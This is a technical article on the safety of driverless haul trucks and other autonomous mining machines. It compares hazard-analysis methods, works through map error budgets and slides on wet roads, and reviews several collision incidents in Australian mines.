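### Four methods tried on the same problems

Hassall and colleagues at the University of Queensland compared STPA with three other methods in one-day workshops in 2021. The first workshop covered driverless haulage, the second an automated longwall (a machine that cuts coal along a wide underground face), and the third a remotely operated coal processing plant. Eight or nine people from industry took part in each.

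HAZID is a structured discussion of what could go wrong, why and with what consequences. FMECA goes through a system's components or functions and asks how each might fail. SAfER looks at the information people need and the strategies they might use, including guessing, copying others and taking shortcuts. Participants rated the methods out of five:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
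|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

SAfER scored highest for effectiveness and HAZID for ease of learning, but the differences are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. The top and bottom effectiveness scores differ by only 0.26, the groups were small, and the post-workshop surveys from the haulage group are missing. Participants agreed more closely about the effectiveness of STPA than of the other methods, and the researchers think it might overtake SAfER in a larger study. The scores also measure participants' opinions of the methods rather than how many real hazards each one found.

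The haulage worksheets are more informative. The STPA group considered what could happen if a driver failed to suspend a truck before approaching it, or suspended the wrong one. It noted that people could speak to the controller, check the mode lights and then approach a faulted truck without suspending it. The group gave this a high priority because someone might wrongly assume the truck was safe. It left the column for design improvements blank.

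But HAZID found the same danger. Its worksheet listed a truck moving off as someone approached, with failure to suspend it as one cause. FMECA also covered failing to suspend the truck and selecting the wrong one. This weakens any claim that conventional methods cannot find hazards in how people and machines interact.

The haulage workshop doesn't prove that HAZID would have predicted the 2019 near miss. It took place on 25 May 2021, more than a year after the near miss and the day after WorkSafe Western Australia approved its report on it, so some participants may well have known what happened. Several people in the study said that HAZID relies on past experience, which makes it less useful for a new system. STPA gives a team a way to search for hazards even when nobody remembers a similar accident.

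Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough. They suggested starting with a diagram of how people and machines interact, as in STPA. Teams could then use HAZID for an existing system, or STPA and FMECA together for a new one, and add parts of SAfER to examine how people make decisions.

### Long lists and missing probabilities

An engineer used to working with failure rates may find this unsatisfying. If a fleet has 40 commands and each can be unsafe in five ways, the analysis has 200 entries before anyone has recorded a cause. The haulage workshop allowed about 75 minutes for each method, in which its STPA group examined only two commands, creating a loading bay and suspending a truck. At that pace, 40 commands would take 25 hours, although an experienced team would be faster.

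STPA would leave the mine with a long list of unsafe commands and no obvious way to decide what to fix first, because it does not calculate how likely each one is. A careful team could spend weeks on unlikely problems before fixing a common one, such as a badly placed screen.

One reply is that precise probabilities would often give false comfort. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a controller will deactivate the wrong vehicle because of a mistaken belief about the network. A calculation that leaves this error out treats its probability as zero, even though it may look more rigorous.

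Rough estimates are still possible. In the combined method that Hassall and colleagues propose, the team rates the likelihood and consequences of each entry. A mine can also count how often people perform a task. Suppose crews recover four stopped trucks a day and forget to suspend one in 200. They would then approach a truck that might drive off about seven times a year. By comparison, one function at the worse end of level d would fail dangerously 0.3 times a year across 50 trucks. Most of the approaches would end harmlessly, but the difference is large enough to put recovery near the top of the list. The mine can check the assumed error rate by watching crews at work, which WorkSafe Western Australia recommends anyway.

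Such estimates work best for frequent tasks and are much weaker for unusual combinations like the October 2018 collision, where a restart, a single passing lane and a truck coming from behind had to coincide. For those cases, it makes more sense to ask how hard the event would be to rule out. Keeping a restarted truck still until it broadcasts its position adds a short wait, so a mine can justify it without an exact probability.

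The lock that enforces the wait is then an ordinary safety function, and engineers can calculate how often it will fail. STPA can therefore give functional safety engineers requirements they might otherwise miss. Rules that depend on people, such as checking the mode lights before approaching a truck, are harder to assess, and a mine has to keep observing whether people still follow them.

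## Does the digital map match the ground?

Separation and route planning both depend on the digital terrain map. If the map is wrong, a truck may end up where nobody expects it, even if the controller follows every procedure and the truck stays exactly in its lane.

A digital map may place an edge a metre from its true position, include a boundary that someone entered incorrectly, or show a road as open before anyone has put up signs. It may also omit important conditions, such as whether the road is wet. The best-documented incidents involve data entry, poor communication and wet roads more than inaccurate surveying.

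### How a site is surveyed

An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, which is too much for keeping a truck in its lane. A mine therefore sets up a base station, a fixed receiver at a surveyed point. The station compares its satellite position with its true one and broadcasts the correction by radio. Survey equipment and trucks that apply the correction can usually find their position to within a few centimetres if they have a clear view of the sky. A high pit wall blocks signals from some satellites and reflects signals from others, so accuracy is often worst near the wall.

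The simplest way to map a road is to drive along it. A surveyor follows each edge in a pickup whose precise receiver records a point every metre or so. If the surveyor stays a little too far from the windrow, the mapped road is narrower than the real one, which is an error on the safe side.

Drones cover more ground, photographing the pit in overlapping strips, and software works out the shape of the surface from how features shift between pictures. Laser scanners on drones, vehicles or tripods measure the surface directly and produce a point cloud, as a truck's lidar does. Both methods also record parked machines and passing dust, which someone has to remove from the data before the survey becomes a map.

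Many excavators and dozers can add to the map as they work because they carry precise receivers that record the height of the bucket, blade or tracks. These records cover only the ground the machine has touched, so they do not show a windrow that has collapsed beside the machine.

Some parts of the map go out of date much faster than others. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety classes haul roads as permanent, semi-permanent (lasting a few weeks to a few months) or temporary (lasting up to a few weeks). The temporary roads lead to loading faces and dumps, so the map is least reliable in the areas where dozers and water carts also work and people are most likely to be near the trucks.

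### From a survey to an open road

A survey records the shape of the ground, but someone has to decide where the trucks may drive. A controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick called this person the "builder". The builder draws the road edges from the survey and fits lanes between them, with clearance on each side of the truck. They then add speed limits, intersections, turning loops, and loading and dumping areas, and draw no-go areas around hazards such as soft ground.

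Software can check part of this work, such as whether a curve is too tight for its speed limit, but a person has to compare the rest with the mine's design and the ground. The Western Australian code of practice for autonomous mining recommends using survey data to validate designs and plans. Once the builder releases the road, the control system can send trucks along it.

The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends that every mine draw a map of its speed zones, with no more than three or four limits, because drivers find a larger number confusing. A driverless truck could follow a different limit every 50 metres, but people sharing the road would find its speed harder to predict. The department treats a posted limit as the maximum for ideal conditions and expects drivers to slow down when the road or weather is worse. With a driverless truck, someone has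 to lower the limit in the map, or the truck has to rely on its traction controls.

### The turning loop that nobody marked

On a night shift in August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste rock at BHP's Jimblebar mine. A controller directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop that would bring it under the bucket of an excavator on the pit floor. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs, marked the intersection on the ground, or told the people driving in the pit how the trucks would use it.

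A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, and tried to get out of the way on realising where it was going. The truck detected the water cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the water cart driver.

*Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, Significant Incident Report No. 226 from the regulator WorkSafe WA, lists inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. Another was that the water cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, even though the cart had a site awareness system.

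The controller's map showed an intersection where the water cart driver's road appeared to have none. A more accurate survey would not have prevented this collision, because the truck was on its assigned path. A sign would have warned the driver to expect turning trucks before any arrived, whereas the display could help only if the driver looked at it in time and understood it.

One remedy is for the control system to keep a new road closed until someone in the pit confirms that the signs are up and that other drivers know about the change. This might leave an excavator idle, but only for a few minutes. A crew in a hurry might confirm without looking, so the system could accept confirmation only from a vehicle at the intersection.

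### Wrong boundaries and forgotten locks

In May 2018, the driverless drill rig crossed into a staffed area because the boundary on its map was wrong, although the cones on the ground were in the right place. Staff had just updated the boundary so that the rig could move to another part of the drill pattern. Precise positioning could not have prevented the incident, because the rig was comparing its position with the wrong line.

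The rig moved slowly enough for a call to the control room to stop it in time. A truck at 40 km/h would cover the remaining 15 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so the same mistake on a haul road would leave almost no time for a call.

Software could catch many such errors by rejecting any boundary that overlaps an area where people are working, as long as the mine has entered those areas in the system too. Someone could also drive along the cones with a precise receiver and compare the recorded line with the boundary in the system. One wrong digit in a coordinate can move a corner by 10 or 100 metres, which even a rough comparison would reveal. An error of half a metre is much harder to spot, but a buffer between the two areas would usually be wide enough to allow for it.

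Forgotten locks, like those at Jimblebar, are harder to catch because an area that someone forgot to lock looks the same on the map as one where nobody is working. The system needs other evidence, such as a light vehicle that has been parked beside an excavator for two minutes. It could then lock the area automatically and ask the driver to confirm. This would sometimes delay trucks unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable. The other problem at Jimblebar, a lock button that someone has not pressed properly, is simpler to solve with a signal in the vehicle that comes on only after the control system has applied the lock.

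### An error budget for the road edge

A map can still be too inaccurate even if everyone enters the right data. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* lists haul-road edges, windrow marking and poor road surfaces among the common factors in incidents reported in Western Australia across all kinds of vehicle.

An error budget shows how much inaccuracy a road can tolerate. If *M* is the planned gap between the side of the truck and the foot of the windrow, the gap that remains in the worst case is

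*M − (p + s + g)*

where *p* is the positioning error, *s* is the survey error and *g* is how far the windrow has moved toward the road since the last survey.

In a hypothetical example, the planned gap is 2 metres, the positioning error is 0.4 metres and the survey error is 0.1 metres. The positioning error includes the truck's errors in following its path and measuring its heading. If the receiver is 10 metres behind the front of the truck, a heading error of one degree puts the front 17 centimetres to one side. In the same example, rain and passing machines push the windrow 10 centimetres closer to the road each day.

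| | Day of survey | 10 days later | After a grader moves the windrow 1.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning error | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Survey error | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Ground change | 0 m | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Total | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.3 m |
| Gap remaining | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | none |

Adding the errors is cautious because it assumes they all point toward the windrow. Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the positioning and survey errors, this gives 0.41 metres instead of 0.5. Ground change should still be added in full, because a windrow that creeps into the road keeps moving in the same direction.

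If the edge moves 10 centimetres a day, the gap disappears after 15 days. Beside an active dump, where the edge might move 50 centimetres a day, it disappears after three days. Halving the survey error would add only half a day in the first case and about two and a half hours in the second. A mine with these figures would gain far more from surveying more often than from buying better survey equipment. It should also survey again after any work that moves an edge, since one pass of a grader can eliminate the whole gap in an afternoon.

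An error in the base station's coordinates cancels out if the surveyors and the trucks both use that station with the same coordinates. If the coordinates are 30 centimetres out, the map and the trucks' measured positions shift together, so the measured distance from a truck to a mapped edge is unaffected. But if someone later corrects the coordinates without correcting the map, every truck's measured position shifts 30 centimetres relative to the mapped edges.

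The budget also depends on the tyres gripping the road. In February 2016, a driverless truck in Western Australia lost traction on a recently watered road and came to rest about four metres outside its lane, which is twice the whole gap in this example.

### Wet roads and missing speed zones

A map can have every edge in the right place and still give the wrong speed for a wet road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that ten of the 53 driverless truck incidents in the Western Australian database involved a loss of traction. Wet roads accounted for 27 per cent of driverless truck incidents in Jimblebar's own records, which include more minor events.

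In July 2017, an empty truck was travelling down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It slowed to 9 km/h within its lane, then left its path, braked hard and slid into a windrow. The initial investigation suggested that someone had put too much water on the ramp, and data from the truck showed that it had operated as designed. In May 2018, another truck slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part and rolled onto its side.

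Two slides ended in collisions between driverless trucks, neither of which put anyone at risk of injury. In March 2019, an empty truck at Jimblebar slid into the path of a loaded one during heavy rain. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mines safety, told the transport magazine ATN that the trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h when they hit. BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed so suddenly, and in a statement quoted in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, it blamed "a fast-moving weather system". The regulator issued an improvement notice, and Chaplyn said it was critical to verify local conditions. In February 2020, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp at an open pit after rain.

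BHP's explanation shows the weakness of relying on people to enter speed zones. Suppose a truck comes down a ramp every two minutes. If someone takes five minutes to notice and report the rain, and the controller takes another five to draw the zone, five trucks will reach the wet ramp at dry-weather speed. The delay will probably be longer in a storm, when the controller has many other problems.

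Driverless trucks have also slid in British Columbia, where they entered the oncoming lane nine times in two weeks of December 2025. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for the first week includes a truck that slid about 94 metres from 33 km/h. The next week's summary lists slides of up to 123 metres. The summaries don't describe the road surface, but ice or snow is a likely cause.

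The 94-metre slide implies an average braking rate of about 0.45 m/s², less than half the lower rate used for the earlier stopping distances. At 0.45 m/s², a truck would have to slow to about 20 km/h to stop within the 36 metres it needs from 40 km/h at 2 m/s². Another truck slid into the oncoming lane from 16 km/h that week, so even 20 km/h may be too fast, and some roads need to be closed until they are safe to drive on.

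A speed zone can also cause a slide. At Jimblebar, speed zones, communication losses and sudden object detections all led to trucks leaving their lanes. If a controller draws a 20 km/h zone just in front of a truck travelling at 40 km/h, the truck may brake hard on the wet road. It is better to reduce the limit in steps, starting well before the wet section. Stopping the fleet, which the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety lists among the options for heavy rain, is also better done in steps. The department also recommends procedures for inspecting affected roads before they reopen.

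Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than those with drivers, but they think an experienced, alert driver would probably notice the road conditions and react. Drivers don't always manage this. The British Columbia summaries from the same winter describe a loaded truck, not listed as autonomous, that slid about 250 metres and spun twice.

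The danger to people depends on who is nearby. In the last week of February 2026, five driverless trucks slid and two ended up in the oncoming lane, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026). In June, a driverless truck going down a ramp slid beside a grader, spun 180 degrees and stopped in the opposite lane, the Government of British Columbia (2026) reported. Graders usually have drivers, and a water cart or pickup could have been coming up the ramp.

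Machines could supply some of this missing information sooner than people do. A water cart already broadcasts its position, so if it also transmitted when its sprays were on, the control system could slow trucks on the wet section automatically. A truck that detects wheel slip could trigger a lower speed limit for the trucks behind it, but the first truck would get no warning. Rain gauges would also help, but a shower can soak one ramp and miss a gauge a kilometre away.

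Accurate driving also wears the road unevenly, because the trucks keep following the same wheel paths. A water cart operator told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that roads had become rougher since driverless haulage began, and suggested varying the paths to avoid "tram tracks", especially at intersections. Shifting the path by half a metre would spread the wear, but it would also use a quarter of the 2-metre gap in the error budget.

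### Change control and field checks

The Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia recommends approving system changes in advance, restricting who can make them, logging them and testing the result. These controls would have been a good defence against both the unmarked loop and the wrong drill boundary.

The number of changes makes it difficult to approve each one properly. If a builder makes 40 changes in a 12-hour shift and each approval takes ten minutes, approvals take more than half the shift. People would soon start approving changes without reading them. The newer traffic code recommends distinguishing minor changes from major ones, which makes the work more manageable if the mine classifies changes by how they affect people on the ground. For example, moving a lane 30 centimetres away from a windrow is minor, while adding an intersection is major even if it takes only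 a few seconds to draw.

Field checks can find problems that nobody can see from the control room, but a quick look from a pickup may miss a lot. NSW Resources' *Near collision between haul truck and light vehicle at Maules Creek Mine* (2023) describes an intersection with several distractions for drivers, including another busy intersection 52.7 metres away and a large rock at the edge of the road. Supervisors had inspected the intersection without identifying these problems, and the mine's road audits did not use survey measurements to check roads against its standards. The trucks there had drivers, but a driverless mine that inspects its roads this way could miss the same problems.

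A better check is to drive a survey vehicle along each new road before it opens and have software compare the measured edges with the mapped ones. The inspector can then concentrate on what the software can't measure, such as whether a driver would see and understand the signs.

### Map versions and automatic updates

Trucks also need the current map. If a truck is out of radio contact when the builder moves a lane, it may keep driving by the old map. Each truck can send its map's version number with its position, and the control system can refuse it a new permission line until it has the current version. Staffed vehicles need the same check, because a driver whose display shows an old map may miss a new intersection. The check is a cheap and reliable protection against outdated copies, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the new map, which every vehicle would then share.

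The software that reads the map also changes. Mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that testing updates before installing them took a lot of effort, partly because manufacturers said little about what had changed. After each update, driving a test truck along a few difficult roads with nobody nearby would show whether the new software still handles the existing map correctly.

Onboard sensing can find changes on the ground between surveys. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns road vehicles on a campus, says people usually mark up detailed maps by hand and then validate them. The paper describes reliable detection of every local change as an open problem. It also discusses a newer approach, online mapping, which automatically generates features such as road boundaries from a vehicle's sensors as it drives.

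The accuracy that researchers accept on city streets may not be enough for a haul road. Their tests commonly count a predicted boundary as correct if it is, on average, within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres of the true line. An error of 1.5 metres would use three quarters of the gap in the error budget. Suppliers of windrow detection should therefore state the error in metres at a given distance, in both dust and clear air.

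Onboard sensing has an advantage over the map for keeping clear of a windrow, because the truck measures the distance directly and errors in its satellite position and in the survey don't matter. However, although the Caterpillar lidar described earlier would record points about 8 centimetres apart at 20 metres, a one-degree alignment error would shift the windrow's measured position by 35 centimetres at that distance. A missing windrow is also harder to detect than a misplaced one, because a lack of reflections could mean a steep drop, thick dust or a surface that absorbs laser light.

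Several trucks can provide better evidence than one. If one truck measures a windrow a metre from its mapped position, the truck's estimate of its own position may be wrong, but if five trucks find the same difference, the windrow has probably moved.

The mine then has to decide whether the map should change automatically, as it does at Yimin. A sensible rule is to let the software narrow a lane, lower a speed limit or close a road by itself, but require a person's approval before it widens or opens anything. A false update would then usually reduce production without sending a truck into a new area, although even a lower speed limit has to take effect gradually on a slippery road.

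Automatic updates would still miss some of the most dangerous mismatches. If trucks had scanned the pit floor at Jimblebar in 2014, the scans could have shown that the turning loop was clear and wide enough to drive on, but the water cart driver would still have needed a sign.

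## Can a driverless truck reverse safely to a staffed loader?

The map changes fastest at the loading face, where driverless trucks also come closest to people. An excavator, a truck and a dozer clearing spilled rock may all work within a few dozen metres of each other, and usually only the truck has no driver. A mine cannot keep them apart, because the truck has to stop within reach of the bucket. Australia's Mining Monthly calls the excavator the exception to separating people from driverless machines, because it still needs an operator in the cab. It adds that the excavator is usually the largest machine in the pit and can take care of itself, which may reassure the operator. However, the excavator's size does not protect an operator who is climbing the ladder to the cab.

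Reversing a truck is dangerous even with a driver. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Coal mine worker trapped by reversing vehicle* (2025) describes a truck that backed up and trapped a worker against a crane parked about 1.1 metres behind it. The truck stopped after the crane's horn sounded, and nobody was seriously hurt. A driverless truck has to reverse at least as safely as this driver did, and people nearby need another way to stop it because it has no driver to hear a horn.

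### Spotting, step by step

With a staffed truck, the excavator operator can raise the bucket to show where to stop, and the truck driver works out the rest. A driverless truck needs an exact position and direction, as the patent application *Vehicle Travel System And Vehicle Travel Control Method* explains. Takeda (2013), in *Drive system for unmanned vehicle and method of drive control*, a Komatsu patent application, describes a design in which the excavator operator does this with three buttons:

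1. The operator holds the bucket where the truck's tray should be and presses "spot". The control system takes the bucket's position as the loading point and generates a route to it.
2. The truck drives to a waiting point near the excavator and stops.
3. When the excavator is ready, the operator presses "come-in". The signal goes by radio to the control system, which sends the truck a command to move.
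4. The truck reverses along the last part of the route, called the final approach, and stops at the loading point.
5. When the tray is full, the operator presses "go" and the truck leaves along an exit route.

Until the excavator moves, the operator needs only the "come-in" and "go" buttons. Caterpillar's trucks work in much the same way. Equipment World's *Cat truck spotting unbundles autonomous features* quotes a company specialist as saying that the loading machine's operator sets the stop point and the trucks back straight into it. This arrangement makes sense because the operator releases the truck from beside the loading area and can see much of it, but it protects people only if the operator is still in the cab when the truck moves.

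The software computes the reverse path from the loading point and the direction the truck should face. The truck normally drives forward to a switchback point, stops and reverses from there. *大型ダンプトラックの土砂積載・積み下ろしのための切り返しを含む経路の自動生成* (2020), a Japanese conference paper by 明河, 大野 and colleagues, places two waypoints in front of the goal so that the truck finishes turning and then reverses with its wheels straight. This also helps people nearby, because a truck that steers while reversing swings its front end sideways. The truck still has to start at the right angle, since any heading error takes it further off course as it reverses.

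*Work machine management apparatus* (Kadono, Hiranaka and colleagues, 2019), another Komatsu patent, describes software that generates several reverse paths from one switchback point to loading points more than a wheel's width apart, so that the trucks don't all cut the same ruts. The software can use the paths in order, at random, or according to a record of where trucks have driven most. A dozer driver working nearby would find a fixed order much easier to predict than a random one.

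### Loading on both sides

If trucks load on only one side, the excavator waits while one truck leaves and the next reverses in. Loading on both sides avoids most of this wait, because one truck can back into position on the left while the excavator fills another on the right. Takeda says the practice is widely accepted for this reason.

One of those sides is usually the excavator's blind side, where the machine's body restricts the operator's view. Precise positioning gets the truck to the right place on that side, but it does not show the operator whether someone is standing there.

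With a truck on each side, the operator also has to send commands to the correct truck. Takeda's system selects the truck by comparing the direction of the excavator's arm with a boundary line between the two sides. This leaves the operator with one fewer decision, but pressing the button just after the arm has crossed the line would send the command to the wrong truck. A display that highlights the selected truck would make this mistake easier to notice. Such a display may matter more as fleets become more efficient, because Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that driverless haulage increases excavator operators' workload by keeping them loading constantly.

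Clean-up is harder to organise when trucks load on both sides of the loader. A dozer has to clear rock that falls from the bucket and the tray before it damages a truck's tyres. The dozer can usually wait safely on the unused side when trucks load on only one, but neither side stays free for long when both are in use. A lane can also switch to the side where a dozer is working, as happened at Jimblebar.

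The control system could close one side automatically whenever a dozer enters it, and keep it closed until the dozer's driver reopens it. Suppose that a clean-up takes 12 minutes, a truck arrives every four minutes, and loading on one side adds 40 seconds per truck. The closure then adds about two minutes of loading time in total. That delay seems acceptable, since the alternative relies on the driver noticing a new line on a screen while watching the blade.

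### Reversing to a dump edge

At the dump site, the truck may have to reverse towards a drop. Kadono and colleagues apply a similar method there, with one switchback point leading to several dumping points. The truck backs up to the windrow, stops and raises its tray to tip the load over the edge.

The windrow marks the edge and gives the sensors something to detect. It can also hold back a truck that arrives slowly, but the truck should not use it as a brake. As the tray rises, more weight shifts to the rear wheels, which stand on the least supported ground. If that ground collapses, the windrow will probably collapse too.

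Small delays also matter near an edge. A truck that starts braking half a second late travels an extra 0.7 metres at 5 km/h, but only 0.3 metres at 2 km/h, so it makes sense to cover the last few metres very slowly.

A more cautious method is to tip the load short of the edge and have a dozer push it over. This keeps the truck on firmer ground, but the dozer has to work at the edge, usually with a driver on board. Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* advertises sensors that allow safe edge dumping with less auxiliary equipment. That could take a dozer driver out of danger, but it could also leave nobody at the dump to notice a crack opening behind the windrow. The mine would still have to inspect the edge, preferably while the trucks are tipping somewhere else.

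### Why reversing is harder to protect

In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick reported that the trucks' object detection systems were not effective in reverse, and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them that the systems had not identified. They gave no failure rate and did not name a manufacturer, so a mine cannot assume that every current truck has the same weakness. The finding is still serious because every truck that backs up to an excavator depends on its rear protection.

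With a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², a truck reversing at 5 km/h stops in about 1.2 metres, so stopping distance is not the main problem. A sensor that covered the nearest 5 or 10 metres well would be enough.

Covering those metres is difficult on such a large machine. Suppose a rear sensor is 4 metres above the ground and its lowest beam points 15 degrees below the horizontal. The beam passes over the head of anyone 1.7 metres tall who is less than about 8.6 metres away. The sensor might detect a person who walks towards the truck from a distance, but it would miss one who steps in from the side at 5 metres. Tilting the lowest beam to 40 degrees would shrink the gap to about 2.7 metres. Mounting the sensor lower would shrink it further, but mud and falling rock would reach the sensor more easily.

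A reversing truck also has to approach some solid objects on purpose, such as a windrow or an excavator. On the haul road it can brake for anything solid ahead, but here that rule would stop it before it arrived. The software therefore has to make an exception for the expected object, and the exception may also cover a person standing right in front of that object. One solution is to let the truck approach only the surveyed windrow or the excavator's reported outline, and to stop it for anything in between. This requires accurate positions for both machines and for the excavator's arm, which moves constantly.

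Suppliers are improving their sensors. Heavy Equipment Guide reports that an agreement with Ouster lets Komatsu replace older two-dimensional lidar with three-dimensional units, some of them short-range. The short-range units could cover the ground behind a truck if Komatsu mounts them there. Caterpillar's next system will use two Luminar lidars, initially in quarries, according to International Mining's *Luminar to supply LiDAR tech for Caterpillar Command for hauling* (2025). They could cover the front and rear, or both could face forward.

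In its current product description, Caterpillar promises to prevent collisions with unexpected objects "in the truck's path". That could include the ground behind a reversing truck, but Caterpillar's 2022 explanation of its lidar gives no separate performance figure for reversing. A mine should ask for one based on tests with an excavator, a windrow and a person all behind the truck.

Guidance for staffed trucks is a different product from driverless haulage. Hexagon's *Autonomously Assisted Mine Equipment* describes software that calculates the best reversing path to the loading position. Komatsu's *Help your operators hit the right load spot the first time* describes centimetre-level guidance for truck and shovel operators. Both can reduce clumsy reversing and contact with the shovel, but following a path accurately does not prevent a truck from hitting a person who has walked onto that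 path.

### Christmas Creek, February 2019

On the night of 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia reversed slowly into a parked one. The moving truck's rear corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. No people or staffed vehicles were involved.

Early reports such as *Not so autonomous* linked the collision to a loss of Wi-Fi coverage. But in the newspaper account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the truck stopped when it lost its connection, as it should have. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed.

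The account does not explain why the truck still moved after the sensor had detected the parked truck. Someone may have cleared the detection as a false alarm, or the software may have stopped treating the parked truck as an obstacle, but both are guesses. Because the sensor had already detected the parked truck, better lidar alone would not necessarily have prevented the collision.

*Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019) quotes Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, as saying that the incident was "not the result of any failure of the ...". Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree and say there was clearly an error of some kind. Their argument is stronger because the system includes the network, the software and the control room as well as the truck. Every component on the truck may have worked, but the system still let the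 truck reverse into an object it had already detected.

### Wilpinjong, May 2019

At Wilpinjong, a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into a staffed excavator. The excavator was not loading the dozer, but the collision shows what can happen when a machine reverses into a space that a staffed machine has entered.

According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the excavator operator returned from a meal break believing that all the dozers had moved to the southern end of the push area. Before restarting, the operator had discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee supervising the dozers and the trainee's instructor, but nobody said where each dozer was. One was still working at the northern end, behind a pile of excavated material that hid it from the operator.

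The excavator did not appear in the dozers' control system either. It carried no Caterpillar tracking equipment, and a damaged sensor on the boom had disabled its separate Leica unit. A camera that could have shown the whole area was unavailable, and its picture had to share a screen with another system. The supervisor could see only through the dozers' own cameras, mostly those on the selected dozer.

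When the excavator passed the end of the windrow, the dozer backed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the pit wall. The dozer hit the excavator several more times in the 14 seconds before it stopped. It stopped only because its tracks had slipped for five seconds, which the control system treated as a fault. The excavator operator had tried to radio for help, but other traffic blocked the call, and the dozer stopped before the operator got through on another channel.

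A dozer meets strong resistance when it pushes rock but should meet very little when it reverses, so engineers could set a much stricter limit for reverse, such as a stop within one second of an unexpected loss of speed. This would probably have prevented most of the later contacts, though not the first.

The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible extra control in its risk assessment but decided it was not reasonably practicable. It also did not consider whether it needed more controls as the fleet grew from one dozer in 2015 to four in 2018. After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with position tracking and an automatic stop system. The mine's earlier decision is hard to defend unless this equipment had only just become available.

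### Goonyella, August 2023

At Goonyella, the truck began to reverse when communications returned, while the excavator's operator was on the way back to the cab. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), which does not name the mine, adds that the truck was already in position and the operator had lowered the bucket to the ground before getting out. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm. The truck was a Caterpillar, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

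From this account, the operator seems to have reached the controls just before the truck arrived. It is unclear whether the operator had released the truck before the outage. If so, the truck may have been acting on an old permission that was still valid in the control system. A "come-in" command means that the excavator is ready when the operator gives the command, but it may no longer be ready after an outage long enough for the operator to leave the cab.

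At 5 km/h, about walking pace, a truck covers 10 metres in about 7 seconds. A person standing in the open can easily step aside in that time, but an operator may need longer to move an excavator's boom. If it takes the operator 2 seconds to notice the truck, 6 to get into the seat and activate the controls, and 4 to swing the boom clear, the truck covers nearly 17 metres in those 12 seconds.

If the operator wears a stop button on their belt and needs 2 seconds to notice the truck and 1 second to press the button, the truck travels 4.2 metres before it receives the signal and another 1.2 metres while it stops. The total is about 5.4 metres, so the button would work if the truck started 10 metres away but not if it started 5 metres away.

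### Testing the remedies

Each remedy addresses a different part of these accidents, and none would have reliably prevented all three.

| Remedy | Christmas Creek | Wilpinjong | Goonyella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only after confirmation | Probably, if someone checked behind the truck | No, the dozer was already working | Yes, if only the seated operator could confirm |
| Seat sensor in the excavator | No | No, the operator was seated | Yes, if an empty seat blocked the truck |
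| Better rear sensing | Uncertain, the lidar had already detected the parked truck | Probably | Possibly, but the excavator was the truck's destination |
| Alarm before moving | No, nobody was there | Unlikely | Possibly, if it gave enough time |
| More space between machines | Yes, if parking was away from reversing paths | Yes | Only while the truck waited |
| Stop control carried by the operator | No, nobody was there | It could have shortened the contact | Yes, if the operator noticed in time and the signal worked |

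The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks mines whether people working with the trucks must confirm by radio before a restart. This confirmation would be most reliable if the control system enforced it. The patent *Method and apparatus for interlocking entrance of unmanned dump truck* describes an interlock that requires a permission command before a truck can enter a work area. A loading system could cancel that permission whenever the connection drops, so that the truck waits for a new "come-in" command.

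Confirming each restart would take little time, perhaps 20 seconds a day if an excavator loses its connection twice a day and each confirmation takes 10 seconds. Suppose a released truck is waiting in one outage out of five, and the operator is out of the cab in one out of 20. If these are independent, both would happen in the same outage about seven times a year at that excavator. Even if these estimates are several times too high, confirmation looks worthwhile.

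A controller hundreds of kilometres away may know that the network is working again without knowing whether the loader operator has returned, so at a loader the operator should give the confirmation from their seat. At a parking area like the one at Christmas Creek, there may be no loader operator, so someone has to check the area in person or with a camera that shows the ground behind the truck.

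The inspectorate also asks mines to consider equipment that detects when an excavator's operator is not seated. Such a sensor could cancel the truck's permission if the operator gets up, even when the network is working normally. The system should restore permission only when the operator presses "come-in" again, because the bucket may still be in the way when the operator sits down, and a bag on the seat could trigger a simple pressure sensor.

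**Alarms.** A ten-second alarm before the truck moved would have given the Goonyella operator about 17 seconds of warning if the truck had 10 metres to cover, compared with 12 seconds in the example above. But excavator operators who load a truck every few minutes will soon stop noticing an alarm that sounds whenever one reverses. A different sound for restarts after an outage would be easier to notice. An alarm would have done little to warn the operator at Wilpinjong, who was in a closed cab facing the pit wall.

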